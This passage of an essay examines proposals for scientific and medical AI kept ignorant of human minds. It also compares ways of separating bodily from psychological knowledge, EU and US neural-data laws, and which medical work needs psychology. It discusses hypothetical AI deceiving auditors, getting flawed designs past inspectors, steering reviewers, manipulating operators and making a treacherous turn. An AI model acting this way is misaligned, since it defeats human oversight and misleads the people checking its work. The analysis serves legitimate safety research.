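# Knowledge of Human Bodies and Knowledge of Human Minds in Scientific AI

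## Why would anyone build a medical AI that knows nothing about minds?

A domain-restricted AI is a system that its builders limit to certain subjects so that it lacks knowledge they believe would make it dangerous. A handful of researchers have proposed such systems since about 2015. Most of these researchers have been at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. They most want to leave out knowledge of human minds, because a system that understands people is better able to deceive or manipulate them. They want to keep science and, in the later proposals, medicine.

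An AI system that designs a drug for an irregular heartbeat needs to know about ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out of heart muscle cells and so set off each beat. It also needs to know a great deal of chemistry, and which liver enzymes break the drug down, because they determine how long a dose lasts. It does not seem to need any idea of what its operators believe, what they are afraid of, or what sort of report would get them to stop checking its work, which is a reason to leave that knowledge out.

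The case suggests a division between two sorts of knowledge. Bodily knowledge is knowledge of molecules, cells, organs and disease that one can state without mentioning what a person believes, wants or feels. Psychological knowledge covers beliefs, desires, emotions, perception and choice, and how they lead people to act. A human model is whatever in an AI system represents how people think, want, judge or act. Programmers can build one in, but a system usually learns it from data. For example, a chatbot trained on billions of pages of human writing learns something that works like a theory of flattery, even though nobody programmed it in.

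### Five proposals, from matter to medicine

The earliest proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety. A "genie", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Yudkowsky's *Behaviorist genie* may understand physical objects and technology as well as it can, but may model minds only through a whitelist, a class of restricted models its designers have approved beforehand. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, the school of psychology that disregarded inner mental life. Yudkowsky thought such a genie might still achieve something very large through its understanding of the physical world, but he conceded that the restriction was severe and that most of the ordinary safety problem would remain. Among other things, the designers would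 need a reliable way to detect whenever the system was modelling a human, which for him included modelling anything that humans had partly affected.

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied on Arbital that the idea was too improbable to deserve much attention. He doubted that anyone would give up so much efficiency for safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its makers could more or less control until it began thinking about people. He said such a fault would show that something was deeply wrong and would cause trouble one way or another.

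In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of MIRI turned the idea into a criticism of their own field. They observed that nearly all practical safety work relied on people to say what good behaviour is. The system learns what people approve of, or imitates how they reason, so the safety method itself puts a human model into the machine. They wanted engineers to try building safe systems without one. They suggested that engineers should decide early whether to model humans, because a human model should be built very well or not at all.

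A year later, Hubinger (2020) named the approach STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The builders train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, to check that it considers nothing outside this sandbox. Hubinger mentioned protein folding and curing major illnesses among the possible benefits. He also noted that a model that stays inside the sandbox could still construct a second model that does not. And a STEM AI could never help with alignment research, since its safety comes from not thinking about people. The world might therefore get powerful new technology, including technology for building more AI, without a better idea of how to make that AI safe.

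The idea then narrowed to biology. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide stop to large AI training runs. He said that if he had infinite freedom to write laws, he might allow one exception, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, not on internet text, and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters even remotely.

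MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from September 2025, describes the exception in detail, using a hypothetical international research centre with unlimited time and a mandate to halt at the first warning sign. The centre would train its medical AI on bare facts that a weaker AI had extracted from the research literature. The note's central idea is that everything a system has to know adds to the danger, and that some subjects add more than others. MIRI guesses that these subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine does: computer programming, computer science and AI research; human psychology; the prediction of individual humans, which is what language models train on; game theory, for reasoning about conflicts; and decision theory, for reasoning about one's own goals and their long-term consequences.

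The ranking is only a guess, and MIRI offers no measurements to support it. MIRI doesn't rank medicine as safe, either. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," and a system that keeps getting better at medicine will sooner or later start to infer that world. Leaving out psychology lets the system get further before the first warning sign, perhaps far enough to find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing. MIRI makes the most detailed case for a medical AI that knows nothing about minds, but it still advises shutting the whole thing down. It would trust at most about ten people to run such a project, and it does not think governments should take its word even about them.

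In ten years the permitted subject narrowed from everything made of matter to the sick human body, which is an odd subject for anyone who wants to stay away from human minds.

### What a human model could do wrong

The best-developed reason for leaving human models out concerns checking whether a system is safe. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The builders are not sure it is safe, so they test it first on made-up city data and then on stranger made-up data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The builders must then decide whether to use the system for the real city.

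Kumar and Garrabrant say that how far inspectors can trust a transit design that looks good depends on whether the system that produced it has a human model. A system without one contains information about transit but little about what impresses people, so if its design looks good, the most likely explanation is that it is good. A system with a human model can optimize either for designs that work or for designs that people approve of. These are usually the same, but when they differ, inspectors may not be able to tell, because they have only human judgement to rely on and the system has learned to satisfy it. They should expect bad designs that look good if those are easier to produce than good ones.

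In a made-up example, suppose that 30 of every 100 designs are good, and that inspectors pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 34 designs pass, and 27 of those, or 79%, are good. If the system understands the inspectors well enough to get 60% of its bad designs past them, 69 designs pass and only 39% of those are good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before and the system knows as much about transit.

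Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A pupil's homework has high mutual information with the answer key she copied it from, so a teacher who marks it against that key learns nothing about her arithmetic. A human model raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the judgement of the people who audit it, which makes the audit less independent.

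Even a system without a human model may end up fooling its inspectors. When they reject a design, the engineers change it and try again, and after enough rounds they may have selected a version that happens to fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only once per redesign, while a system with a human model can adapt to its judges continually.

The argument is weaker for the heart drug than for the transit network, because part of the audit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Heart cells in a dish respond to a compound the same way however persuasive the accompanying report is. But people still rely largely on such reports to decide which of a thousand candidate molecules to synthesise and whether an odd liver reading is worth a delay. A system with knowledge of how its readers think could do harm by swaying these decisions.

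Manipulation is the more familiar worry. A system with a good psychological model of its operators could much more easily hide what it was doing, break into a protected computer or talk them into something, because it could work out which mistakes they tend to make and how they would respond to its actions. Knowing how to manipulate people does not make a system do it, but Kumar and Garrabrant point to the risk of bugs. Even with a complete theory of safe AI, the first team to apply it will probably make errors, so every design close to the intended one should be harmless too. A system that predicts people accurately is close in design to one that uses its predictions against them.

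This also partly answers Christiano. A system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people does have something wrong with it, but its builders may not know that yet, and until they do, its ignorance of people limits the harm the fault can cause. Kumar and Garrabrant's starkest example is a mistaken plus or minus sign. With that mistake, a system built to solve puzzles would be bad at puzzles, while a system whose objective is a detailed representation of what people want would work towards the opposite. Even a correct representation has its dangers, because a hostile party can threaten the things the system has learned to protect.

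The other two reasons are stranger. Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for the possibility that a computation inside an AI might itself be a being that can suffer. Predictive models of people are always under pressure to become more accurate, and a sufficiently accurate one may share whatever makes people matter morally. Yudkowsky argues in an encyclopedia entry that even a model that treats parts of the mind abstractly might compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious. There could be an enormous number of these models, since a system might consider many possible versions of each living person. Even reading the instructions on a toaster oven could lead a system to model a person this way, because it means working out what their author had in mind. Yudkowsky writes that literally nobody outside MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford ever talks about the problem. Whole-brain models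 also raise the question of whether a simulated brain would count as a person.

The remaining worry is that a program that predicts people's goal-directed behaviour well may come to contain a part that pursues goals nobody chose. Hubinger accepts a version of this, and hopes that a model without humans in it would be easier to keep from becoming an agent. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is real but small.

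These reasons call for different degrees of ignorance. Simulated persons and unintended agents become a concern only if the AI's model of humans is detailed enough to work something like a human. A crude statistical model that predicted which reports the operators read closely and which they skim would raise neither concern, but it would be enough to spoil an audit. For a medical AI of modest power, auditing and manipulation are therefore the reasons to take seriously.

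*Thoughts on Human Models* also describes a drawback of building AI that doesn't model people. Somebody has to tell the system what to do, and most of what people want from a task goes unsaid. A system that models people can fill in the rest, but one that doesn't needs a specification so complete that nothing important depends on guessing. Experience with explicit objectives suggests that something important always gets left out. It is also hard to keep information about people out of the task. A transit network is designed for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

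### Garrabrant and Shah on where the danger lies

In February 2021, Garrabrant debated the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who was much less enthusiastic about it. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the range of human abilities.

Shah began by saying that systems model humans to varying degrees, say from 0 to 10, so the question has no yes-or-no answer. He said the number depends mainly on the task, with physics and engineering low on the scale and sales and marketing high. In his view, the training method matters much less, and one could use human feedback to build an excellent AI physicist that knew little about people.

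Garrabrant objected that how much a system learns about people depends on what they grade. If they grade only results, such as whether an equation has the right solution, the system learns little about them. If they also grade the reasoning, as most safety methods would have them do, it learns their ideas of how to think too. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed that grading the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and add about one per cent to that in a sales system, but he admitted that he had made up the ten.

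Modelling people had always seemed to Garrabrant "close" to deceiving them, and he now had a clearer idea of why, based on what an observer can tell from looking inside the system. He thought that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to distinguish a model that is thinking brilliantly about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a model represents humans for legitimate purposes or to manipulate them. So the line should be drawn between physics and people, with all modelling of people forbidden, because an inspector might be able to enforce that.

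This is a better argument than anything in the 2019 essay. The rule that matters is "Do not manipulate anyone", but on Garrabrant's account nobody can check whether an AI follows it. A rule against modelling anyone might be checkable, though it would also forbid a lot of harmless and useful thinking. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general but agreed that checking gets harder as the permitted behaviour gets closer to manipulation.

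They differed over what happens as systems improve. For a system somewhat smarter than people, Shah mostly accepted the case for safety through ignorance. He was worried about a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. A system has to understand people to fool them in this way. For a system far smarter than people, he found the approach more frightening than the alternatives. Such a system might well have goals of some kind, and more resources would help with almost any goal. To get them, it would have to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It could do so very quickly, and it would then understand people without having been taught to be on anyone's side. Garrabrant did not dispute this. He had never wanted anyone to rely on the approach forever, and MIRI took much the same position in its 2025 note, insisting on stopping early.

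Both men thought the plan would probably fail. Garrabrant wanted people to work on it anyway, because he trusted no other plan and few were trying this one. Shah thought better oversight had a much greater chance of success and would have put the effort there. They mostly agreed on the narrower point that it is worth steering AI towards work like physics and away from work like marketing.

Medicine is much harder to place on Shah's scale than either of those. Physics is the easy case for everyone in this debate because its facts would be the same if people had never existed. A system could know all about superconductors without containing a single fact about anyone, but no fact of human biology is independent of people in this way. During the questions after the debate, Donald Hobson, a listener, complained that mutual information with humans was too low a bar. He suggested counting only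 the information left over once the system knows physics and the other background facts about the universe. Garrabrant replied that he had never meant mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept might not exist yet. The choice of measure hardly matters for a physics system. A medical system contains a lot of information about humans from the start, and its builders would want to know how much of it concerns human minds.

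Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, illustrates the general difficulty with an AI meant to be superb at predicting everything in the world except the contents of one basement. Most facts are connected to many others, so a system under pressure to predict the rest of the house would probably build something that served as a model of the basement without officially being one. He wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to prevent this, and that a practical exclusion might only need to be good enough for its purpose.

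The knowledge needed to design a heart drug is close to knowledge of minds. Neurons, too, use ion channels to fire, and some of these are closely related to the ones in heart muscle. A system that designs heart drugs also has to know about adrenaline, because it makes the heart race, and fear is one of the things that releases it. Shah's example of first-rate science without human models was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and it is a fair example. But most of medicine lies somewhere between protein structure and patients' emotions, and it is far from obvious how an inspector looking for thoughts about people would classify it.

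## Where could the line between bodily and psychological knowledge be drawn?

Anyone deciding which facts a medical AI may learn would need a rule for telling knowledge of bodies from knowledge of minds. The proposals for domain-restricted AI do not supply a precise one. There are at least four candidates:

- By discipline: admit whatever belongs to anatomy, physiology, biochemistry, genetics or pharmacology, and exclude whatever belongs to psychology or psychiatry.
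- By vocabulary: exclude every statement that needs a word for a belief, a desire or a feeling.
- By level of description: admit accounts of people as physical things or as working mechanisms, and exclude accounts of them as agents who act for reasons.
- By use: exclude any knowledge, however worded, that gives a behavioural handle, meaning that it lets a system predict or change what people do.

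We can test these rules on six facts from an imaginary hospital. A blood sample shows a high level of cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release every morning and under stress. A woman rates the pain from her surgical wound at seven out of ten. A man who has fasted for a scan is hungry. A patient who stopped taking heroin yesterday is in opioid withdrawal, so he is sweating, his pupils are wide and he craves another dose. A teacher with depression has spent a month feeling low and hopeless, sleeping badly and not caring about her work. A man waiting for a procedure has just had midazolam, a sedative that leaves him drowsy and calm by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons. Doctors use facts like these every day, and a medical AI would do worse without them.

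### Sorting by discipline or by vocabulary

Sorting by discipline takes the least effort, because librarians have already done most of the sorting. The US National Library of Medicine indexes biomedical papers under a tree of subject headings, and one branch is Psychiatry and Psychology. Engineers could remove everything on that branch from the training data. MIRI's list of dangerous subjects, which includes human psychology, also draws the line by discipline.

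The cortisol reading belongs to endocrinology and the sedative to pharmacology, so both are included, while depression belongs to psychiatry and is excluded. Pain, hunger and withdrawal belong to both bodily and psychological knowledge. A physiologist traces pain from the nerve endings to the spinal cord, while a psychologist asks why the same wound hurts more in a frightened patient, and the library's tree allows one heading to appear on several branches. If the engineers drop every paper that involves psychology, they lose a good deal of physiology, but dropping only the purely psychological papers leaves a good deal of psychology in.

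The rule also gives bad results where its answers are clear. Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, and over the years it can damage the kidneys. An AI with no knowledge of psychiatry would see the kidney damage without knowing why anyone had prescribed the lithium. Yet the rule counts neuroscience as physiology, and neuroscientists have studied for decades how dopamine-releasing neurons respond when a reward is better than expected. That work is a theory of how habits form, and the rule would allow the AI to learn it.

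A rule of vocabulary classifies a fact by the words people use to state it, regardless of where the fact comes from. The rough definition of bodily knowledge is a rule of this kind. Under it, the cortisol reading counts as bodily because it is a concentration in a blood sample, while pain, hunger and depression do not count. The other two examples are only partly bodily. Sweating and wide pupils count but craving does not, and the sedative's effect on neurons counts but the calm does not.

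This shuts out far too much. Nausea, dizziness, itching and breathlessness are all feelings, and they are common side effects of ordinary drugs. A system designing a drug for an irregular heartbeat could not learn that its patients have palpitations, which are heartbeats they can feel. A crude word filter would be even worse. It could block "respiratory depression", the slowed breathing that kills people who overdose on opioids, because "depression" can also refer to mood.

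More worryingly, the rule is meant to keep psychology out, but it would let in the whole school of behaviourism. Skinner's behaviourists had a fair amount of success at predicting and controlling behaviour without using any of the forbidden words. Skinner found that a pigeon pecks fast and persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks, and slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule. One can state that finding, and its application to gamblers, entirely in terms of pecks, coins and lever pulls. The rule would also allow a table of which web page layouts lead to which clicks.

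### Dennett's stances and Marr's levels

Both rules so far sort statements. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a more fundamental distinction between ways of predicting things. From the physical stance, one predicts a chess computer's next move from its materials and the laws of physics, by tracking every voltage. From the design stance, one ignores the voltages, reads the program and assumes that the machine works as designed. From the intentional stance, one ignores the program too, treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win, works out what it ought to believe about the board, and predicts that it will make the best move it can find. This last method is by far the quickest, and people use it constantly to predict one another.

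The design stance also works for living things because evolution, though not a designer, has shaped their organs to do particular jobs. A physiologist who calls the heart a pump is using this stance. The rule would then admit knowledge used in the physical and design stances and exclude knowledge used only in the intentional stance.

A rule based on the design stance handles hospital cases better than the rule of vocabulary does. Pain counts as bodily knowledge when it is treated as an alarm for damaged tissue, and hunger when it is treated as part of the machinery that keeps the body's energy supply steady. Neither counts when it is treated as a reason for doing something, such as bribing a porter for food. In withdrawal, the sweating and even the craving have a design-stance explanation, because the nervous system has adjusted to a drug that is suddenly missing, but the patient's plan for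 getting heroin does not. In depression, broken sleep falls on the bodily side, and hopelessness, which is a belief about the future, falls on the psychological side. Cortisol readings and sedatives are clearly bodily.

The rule shuts out some useful medicine. If a patient stopped taking her tablets because she thought they were making her fat, chemistry alone can't explain her blood results. The rule's worse fault is that it admits much of the knowledge that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, about the mistakes operators tend to make. The intentional stance assumes that people are more or less rational. Where they are not, Dennett advises falling back on the design stance, which is on the permitted side of his line, and looking for the quirk in the mechanism. Optical illusions, lapses of attention and the carelessness of tired people are all such quirks.

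A line based on stances would also be hard to apply in practice, because a stance is a way of using knowledge and can't be identified from the training data. Developers could use the same heart-rate record to train a model of the circulation or a model of what frightens the patient. An inspector would have to look inside the trained system to see how it arrives at its predictions. The physical stance also has no upper limit on what it can predict. Dennett himself imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone.

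David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave a second version of the same idea in *Vision* (1982). He held that one can understand any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers the symbols it uses and the steps it takes. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. At the computational level, a shop's cash register adds up prices, because addition is the right way to combine them. At the level of representation and algorithm, it uses decimal digits and carries the tens. At the level of implementation, it uses cogs or transistors. A rule built on Marr's levels would admit knowledge of the implementation and exclude knowledge of the other two levels.

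In each of the six cases, this rule would keep knowledge of molecules and nerve fibres but remove knowledge of the job they do. That is unworkable for medicine, because organs with no mental life also have a computational level. One job of the kidneys is to keep the saltiness of the blood steady, and a system that did not know this could not recognise kidney failure. One could relax the rule for the kidneys and keep it for the brain, but then someone would have to decide which brain functions are mental. Marr's levels don't help with that decision, because breathing and ambition both have all three levels.

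Dennett's line is therefore the better of the two. It separates treating a person as a mechanism from treating her as someone with a point of view, which is roughly the distinction that someone worried about manipulation would draw. However, it is also possible to manipulate a person by treating her as a mechanism.

### Sorting by what the knowledge lets a system do

If the worry is about prediction and manipulation, one could exclude any knowledge that makes them possible, without settling the philosophical question of what counts as psychological. But such knowledge varies greatly in how much it helps a system predict or influence behaviour. It helps to separate four grades, using the example of a system whose reports go to human reviewers for approval.

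Group prediction is the weakest. The system can forecast how common an act will be in a population, for instance that night-shift reviewers will miss more errors than day-shift reviewers, but it cannot predict which reviewer will miss which error.

A system capable of individual prediction can forecast one person's behavior more accurately than it could from the average of her group. For example, it might predict that a particular reviewer, who slept four hours, will approve the report without opening the appendix.

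State change is the system's power to alter a person's condition. It can make her sleepier, calmer or more impulsive, but she still decides what to do in that condition. A drowsy reviewer may approve the report without checking it carefully, or she may put it off until tomorrow.

Steering means leading a person to a chosen belief or act. The system aims to get the reviewer's signature, so it leads her to believe that the appendix is in order, and she signs.

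The four grades are not strictly ordered. Somebody who put a sedative in a town's water supply would change thousands of people's states without being able to predict any of them. Knowledge can also vary in amount within a grade, as mutual information, Kumar and Garrabrant's measure for audits, shows. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all reports, so each decision carries one bit of uncertainty. Data that let a system guess her decision correctly 60% of the time remove about 0.03 bits, while data that raise its accuracy to 90% remove about 0.53. Both cases are individual prediction, but the second involves nearly twenty times as much information about her decision.

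Steering is measured in the opposite direction, by how much her decision depends on the outcome the system was aiming at. If the system aims at approval for a random half of its reports and at rejection for the rest, and she decides as it intended 90% of the time, the figure is again 0.53 bits, but the information has travelled from the system to her. A sedative might almost completely determine whether she is drowsy and still score close to zero on which way she decides.

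The table applies the four rules to the six cases. Taken literally, the rule of use would exclude all six, so its column gives the highest grade of handle available to someone who knew the fact and was in charge of the patient's care. Marr's levels have no column because they give the same result for every case.

| Case | By discipline | By vocabulary | By level (Dennett) | By use: highest grade |
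|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol reading | In | In | In | Group prediction |
| Pain | Claimed by both sides | Out | In as an alarm, out as a reason | Steering |
| Hunger | Claimed by both sides | Out | In as regulation, out as a reason | Steering |
| Opioid withdrawal | Claimed by both sides | Sweating in, craving out | Symptoms in, plans out | Steering |
| Depression | Out | Out | Broken sleep in, hopelessness out | Individual prediction |
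| Action of a sedative | In | Effect on neurons in, calm out | In | State change |

No two columns agree. The cortisol reading comes closest to being safe under every rule. A single reading reveals little about one person because infections, steroid tablets and the time of day all change the level, though averages over a whole ward might still show which shifts are stressful. Depression, which the first two rules exclude, gives only moderate power over a person. One can guess that the teacher will cancel her plans, but her low mood does not make her do what someone else chooses. Pain, hunger and withdrawal give the most power. A person in withdrawal will do a great deal for whoever holds the next dose, and threats of pain and hunger have long made people obey. Using any of these takes no insight into anyone's character. So the facts that look most bodily do not reliably give the least power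 over people.

The rule of use is the only one of the four that directly addresses the danger, but it needs a threshold, and every threshold has a problem. Excluding all knowledge that helps predict group behaviour would remove epidemiology, since the study of lung cancer is largely a study of who smokes. Excluding knowledge that helps predict individual behaviour would remove even knowledge of broken legs, since a person with a broken leg will almost certainly not go running tomorrow. The rule could be limited to what people choose to do, but "choose" is a psychological term, so one of the other three rules would be needed to define what it covers. Excluding knowledge of how to change mental states would remove anaesthetics, as well as heart drugs such as beta blockers, which slow a racing heart by blocking adrenaline and which musicians take for stage fright.

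The remaining option is to draw the line at knowledge that makes steering people possible, but such knowledge is hard to recognise because it lies in combinations of facts. Suppose that half of all reviewers are careless in the morning and the other half in the evening, depending on their body clocks, and that half of all reviews take place in the morning and half in the evening. Neither the time of a review nor the reviewer's body clock reveals on its own whether she will be careless, but together they determine it. An inspector who examined the facts one at a time would pass both, since each is ordinary physiology.

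Garrabrant judges a line by whether an inspector could enforce it, and by this standard the rules that track the danger best generally rank lowest. A librarian can apply the rule of discipline and a clerk can apply the rule of vocabulary, but neither tracks the danger very well. The stances track it better, but applying them requires tools for looking inside a trained system. The rule of use tracks it best, but an inspector can apply it only by testing what the finished system can do.

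### The same difficulty in law

Lawmakers have had to draw a similar line for a different reason, privacy. Article 3(39) of the European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as systems for inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that a recital (an explanatory note at the front of the Act) gives examples of emotions, from happiness to contempt, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, unless they are used for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are legal but count as high-risk.

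The distinction is mostly one of vocabulary. Anger counts as an emotion and tiredness as a physical state, regardless of how anyone uses the information. According to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines do not class a system that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue and suggests a break as emotion recognition. But they do not let employers rely on the medical exception to monitor stress or burnout, even though burnout is largely exhaustion. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, calls the line between emotion and pain or fatigue thin, because all of them show on the face. It adds that the Act does not separate emotion from mood. On that reading, it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that detects the teacher's low mood but is not a medical device.

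The Act is vaguest about intentions, the term in its general definition of emotion recognition most closely tied to behaviour. The wording of the ban does not mention them, and none of the recital's examples is an intention. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems not to cover them. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the Commission's guidelines as extending the ban to intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority takes the same broad view. One of the Commission's examples is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, and the second of these inferences is a prediction of an individual's behaviour.

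The ban also has larger gaps. It protects workers but not customers, so a call centre may track its callers' feelings. It also doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text, although most AI systems work best with text. Lawmakers' doubts about the technology partly explain why the ban is so narrow. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives their reasons for mistrusting emotion recognition, including that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them the same way. The same article bans manipulative techniques separately, so the Act treats inferring people's emotions and manipulating people as different problems.

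American states have instead defined a type of data by where it comes from, without naming mental states. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information that a device can process and that comes from measuring activity in a person's central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body). The act opens with findings that such data can reveal mental states and emotions. Its operative part makes neural data a kind of "biological data", which counts as sensitive only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. An earlier draft, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), described biological data as data that *could* be used to identify someone, which would have covered much more data.

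One could read the final act as protecting all neural data regardless of use, since its findings list neural data as a separate item. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, reads the act as protecting neural data only when it is used to identify people, and notes that companies do not currently use it that way. On his reading, Colorado's mental privacy law covers few if any actual cases. For example, it would not cover a headband that reported its wearer's moods to an advertiser who already knew her name.

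California also counts measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems, but it leaves out whatever a company infers from "nonneural information". *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) explains that the stricter protections apply only when a business collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about a consumer. This condition is much closer to the actual worry than Colorado's test is. Connecticut's 2025 act, as quoted in the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), covers any information that comes from measuring central nervous system activity. It has no exception for inferences and no condition about use, but it leaves out the peripheral nerves.

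A headband might infer that its wearer is anxious from her brain's electrical activity, and a watch might infer the same thing from her pulse and sweat. California and Connecticut would give the headband's recordings special protection, and Colorado would probably not. The watch's data would very likely get no special protection in any of the three states, even though they reveal the same thing about her. In California, the watch's result is an inference from non-neural information; in Connecticut, it does not involve the central nervous system; and in Colorado, nobody is using it to identify her.

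The gap is at least partly deliberate. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for several of these laws, advises states not to cover inferences from non-neural sensors. It argues that such data are much less sensitive and that the companies that collect them would fight the bills. Its briefing offers no measurements to show that the data are less sensitive, though its political judgement may well be sound. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in June 2025 against widening the definition to include such inferences. Victory argues that an emotional state inferred from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech is no different in practice from one that a device infers from nerve signals, and could be more revealing. But it is hard to limit a definition on that basis, because the nervous system takes part in almost everything a body does. A definition broad enough to cover the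 watch might also cover the movements of a computer mouse.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, chose the broad definition. In November 2025, its 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, guidance that UN News (2025) describes as non-binding. According to UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, it covers neural data and also indirect or non-neural data from which someone could infer a mental state, such as eye tracking, variations in heart rate and skin conductance. The definition therefore includes such data when a watch records it.

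This applies the rule of use to inferences about the mind, and it has that rule's usual fault of covering too much. Much of medicine allows some inference about a mental state. A cortisol reading, for example, allows a weak one. The commissions' examples of mental states include a person's level of consciousness, which would make the depth of a patient's sedation a mental fact, although European law treats even fatigue as a physical state. The commissions also mention fatigue and stress together, as things that employers might monitor to keep lorry drivers safe, whereas the European Commission's guidelines separate the two legally.

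UNESCO's text addresses the stronger grades of handle, which the state privacy laws mostly do not. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* lists proposals to prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, to restrict its use for nudging, and to forbid marketing to people while they sleep. American legislators have begun to propose similar limits. Some of the bills surveyed in Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) count information derived from behaviour as neural data. A Vermont bill would forbid anyone to use a brain-computer interface to bypass a person's conscious decision-making without specific written consent, which is close to a legal definition of steering and does not depend on specifying which data are neural.

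Most of these texts also allow exceptions for medicine, depending on who is drawing the inference and for what purpose. A hospital may use a certified device to read a patient's emotions, but her employer may not. Colorado leaves clinical devices to the laws on health records. The Commission's guidelines add that data collected under the medical exception must not serve any other purpose. An organisation can obey this rule by locking files and disciplining employees who open them, but the builders of a medical AI have no equivalent controls over what it has learned. A system that has learned from cardiology records how frightened people behave still has that knowledge when it writes a report for a frightened operator.

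## Which medical work needs knowledge of minds?

A medical AI that knew nothing about minds would be limited in some jobs more than others, because some medical research needs no psychological knowledge while other research needs it at every stage.

### From protein structures to painkillers

Predicting a protein's structure requires no knowledge of minds, because a protein folds the same way whether a person is frightened or calm. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. AlphaFold compares the chain's sequence with related sequences from other species and predicts the position of each atom. Researchers can check its predictions against shapes that laboratories have measured with X-rays. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), which makes the company's case for AI in biology,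 puts the number of published AlphaFold predictions at more than 200 million.

Finding a target for a cancer drug requires hardly any knowledge of minds. A target is a molecule that the drug can act on, ideally one that tumour cells have in abundance and healthy cells lack. OpenAI describes a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, whose DNA test had found no mutation that pointed to a treatment. Valius, a start-up that uses ChatGPT, measured which genes were active in the tumour and found that it was making large amounts of DLL3, a protein on the cell surface that some newer drugs attack. OpenAI is promoting its own product, and it gives no outcome for the patient. But the search is typical of the work, and it didn't require knowing what the patient was thinking.

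Painkillers are different because an AI that knew only about human bodies could not finish developing one. Vertex, an American drug company, developed suzetrigine to block NaV1.8, a sodium channel found mainly in the nerves that carry pain signals. Most of the design problem was chemistry, because the molecule had to fit this channel without affecting closely related ones in the heart and brain. But to learn whether the drug relieved pain, Vertex had to ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. No blood test or scan can yet replace that question, and neither can watching the patients. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* gives the examples of a Spartan who feels pain without showing it and a faker who shows emotions without having them.

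Suzetrigine relieved pain after surgery, and US regulators approved it for short-term pain in January 2025. In a 12-week sciatica trial, Vertex reported that average pain scores fell by 2.02 points on suzetrigine and by 1.98 on a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The biology of NaV1.8, the sodium channel that suzetrigine blocks, doesn't explain why pain fell by about two points in people taking the placebo.

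Ulrike Bingel and colleagues showed in 2011 how far a patient's beliefs can alter the effect of even a strong drug. They applied painful heat to 22 volunteers before and during a steady infusion of the opioid remifentanil. On a scale of 0 to 100, the volunteers rated the pain at 66 before the drug and at 55 while it was running without their knowledge. When the researchers said that the drug had started, the rating dropped to 39. When they falsely said that it had stopped, the rating rose to 64, almost as high as before the drug, although the dose had never changed.

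### Expectation and adherence in trials

Clinical trials have to deal with such effects, and they usually do so without explaining them. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or the placebo and keep both patients and staff from knowing who got which. Both groups then have much the same hopes, so subtracting the placebo group's average improvement from the drug group's removes most of the effect of those hopes.

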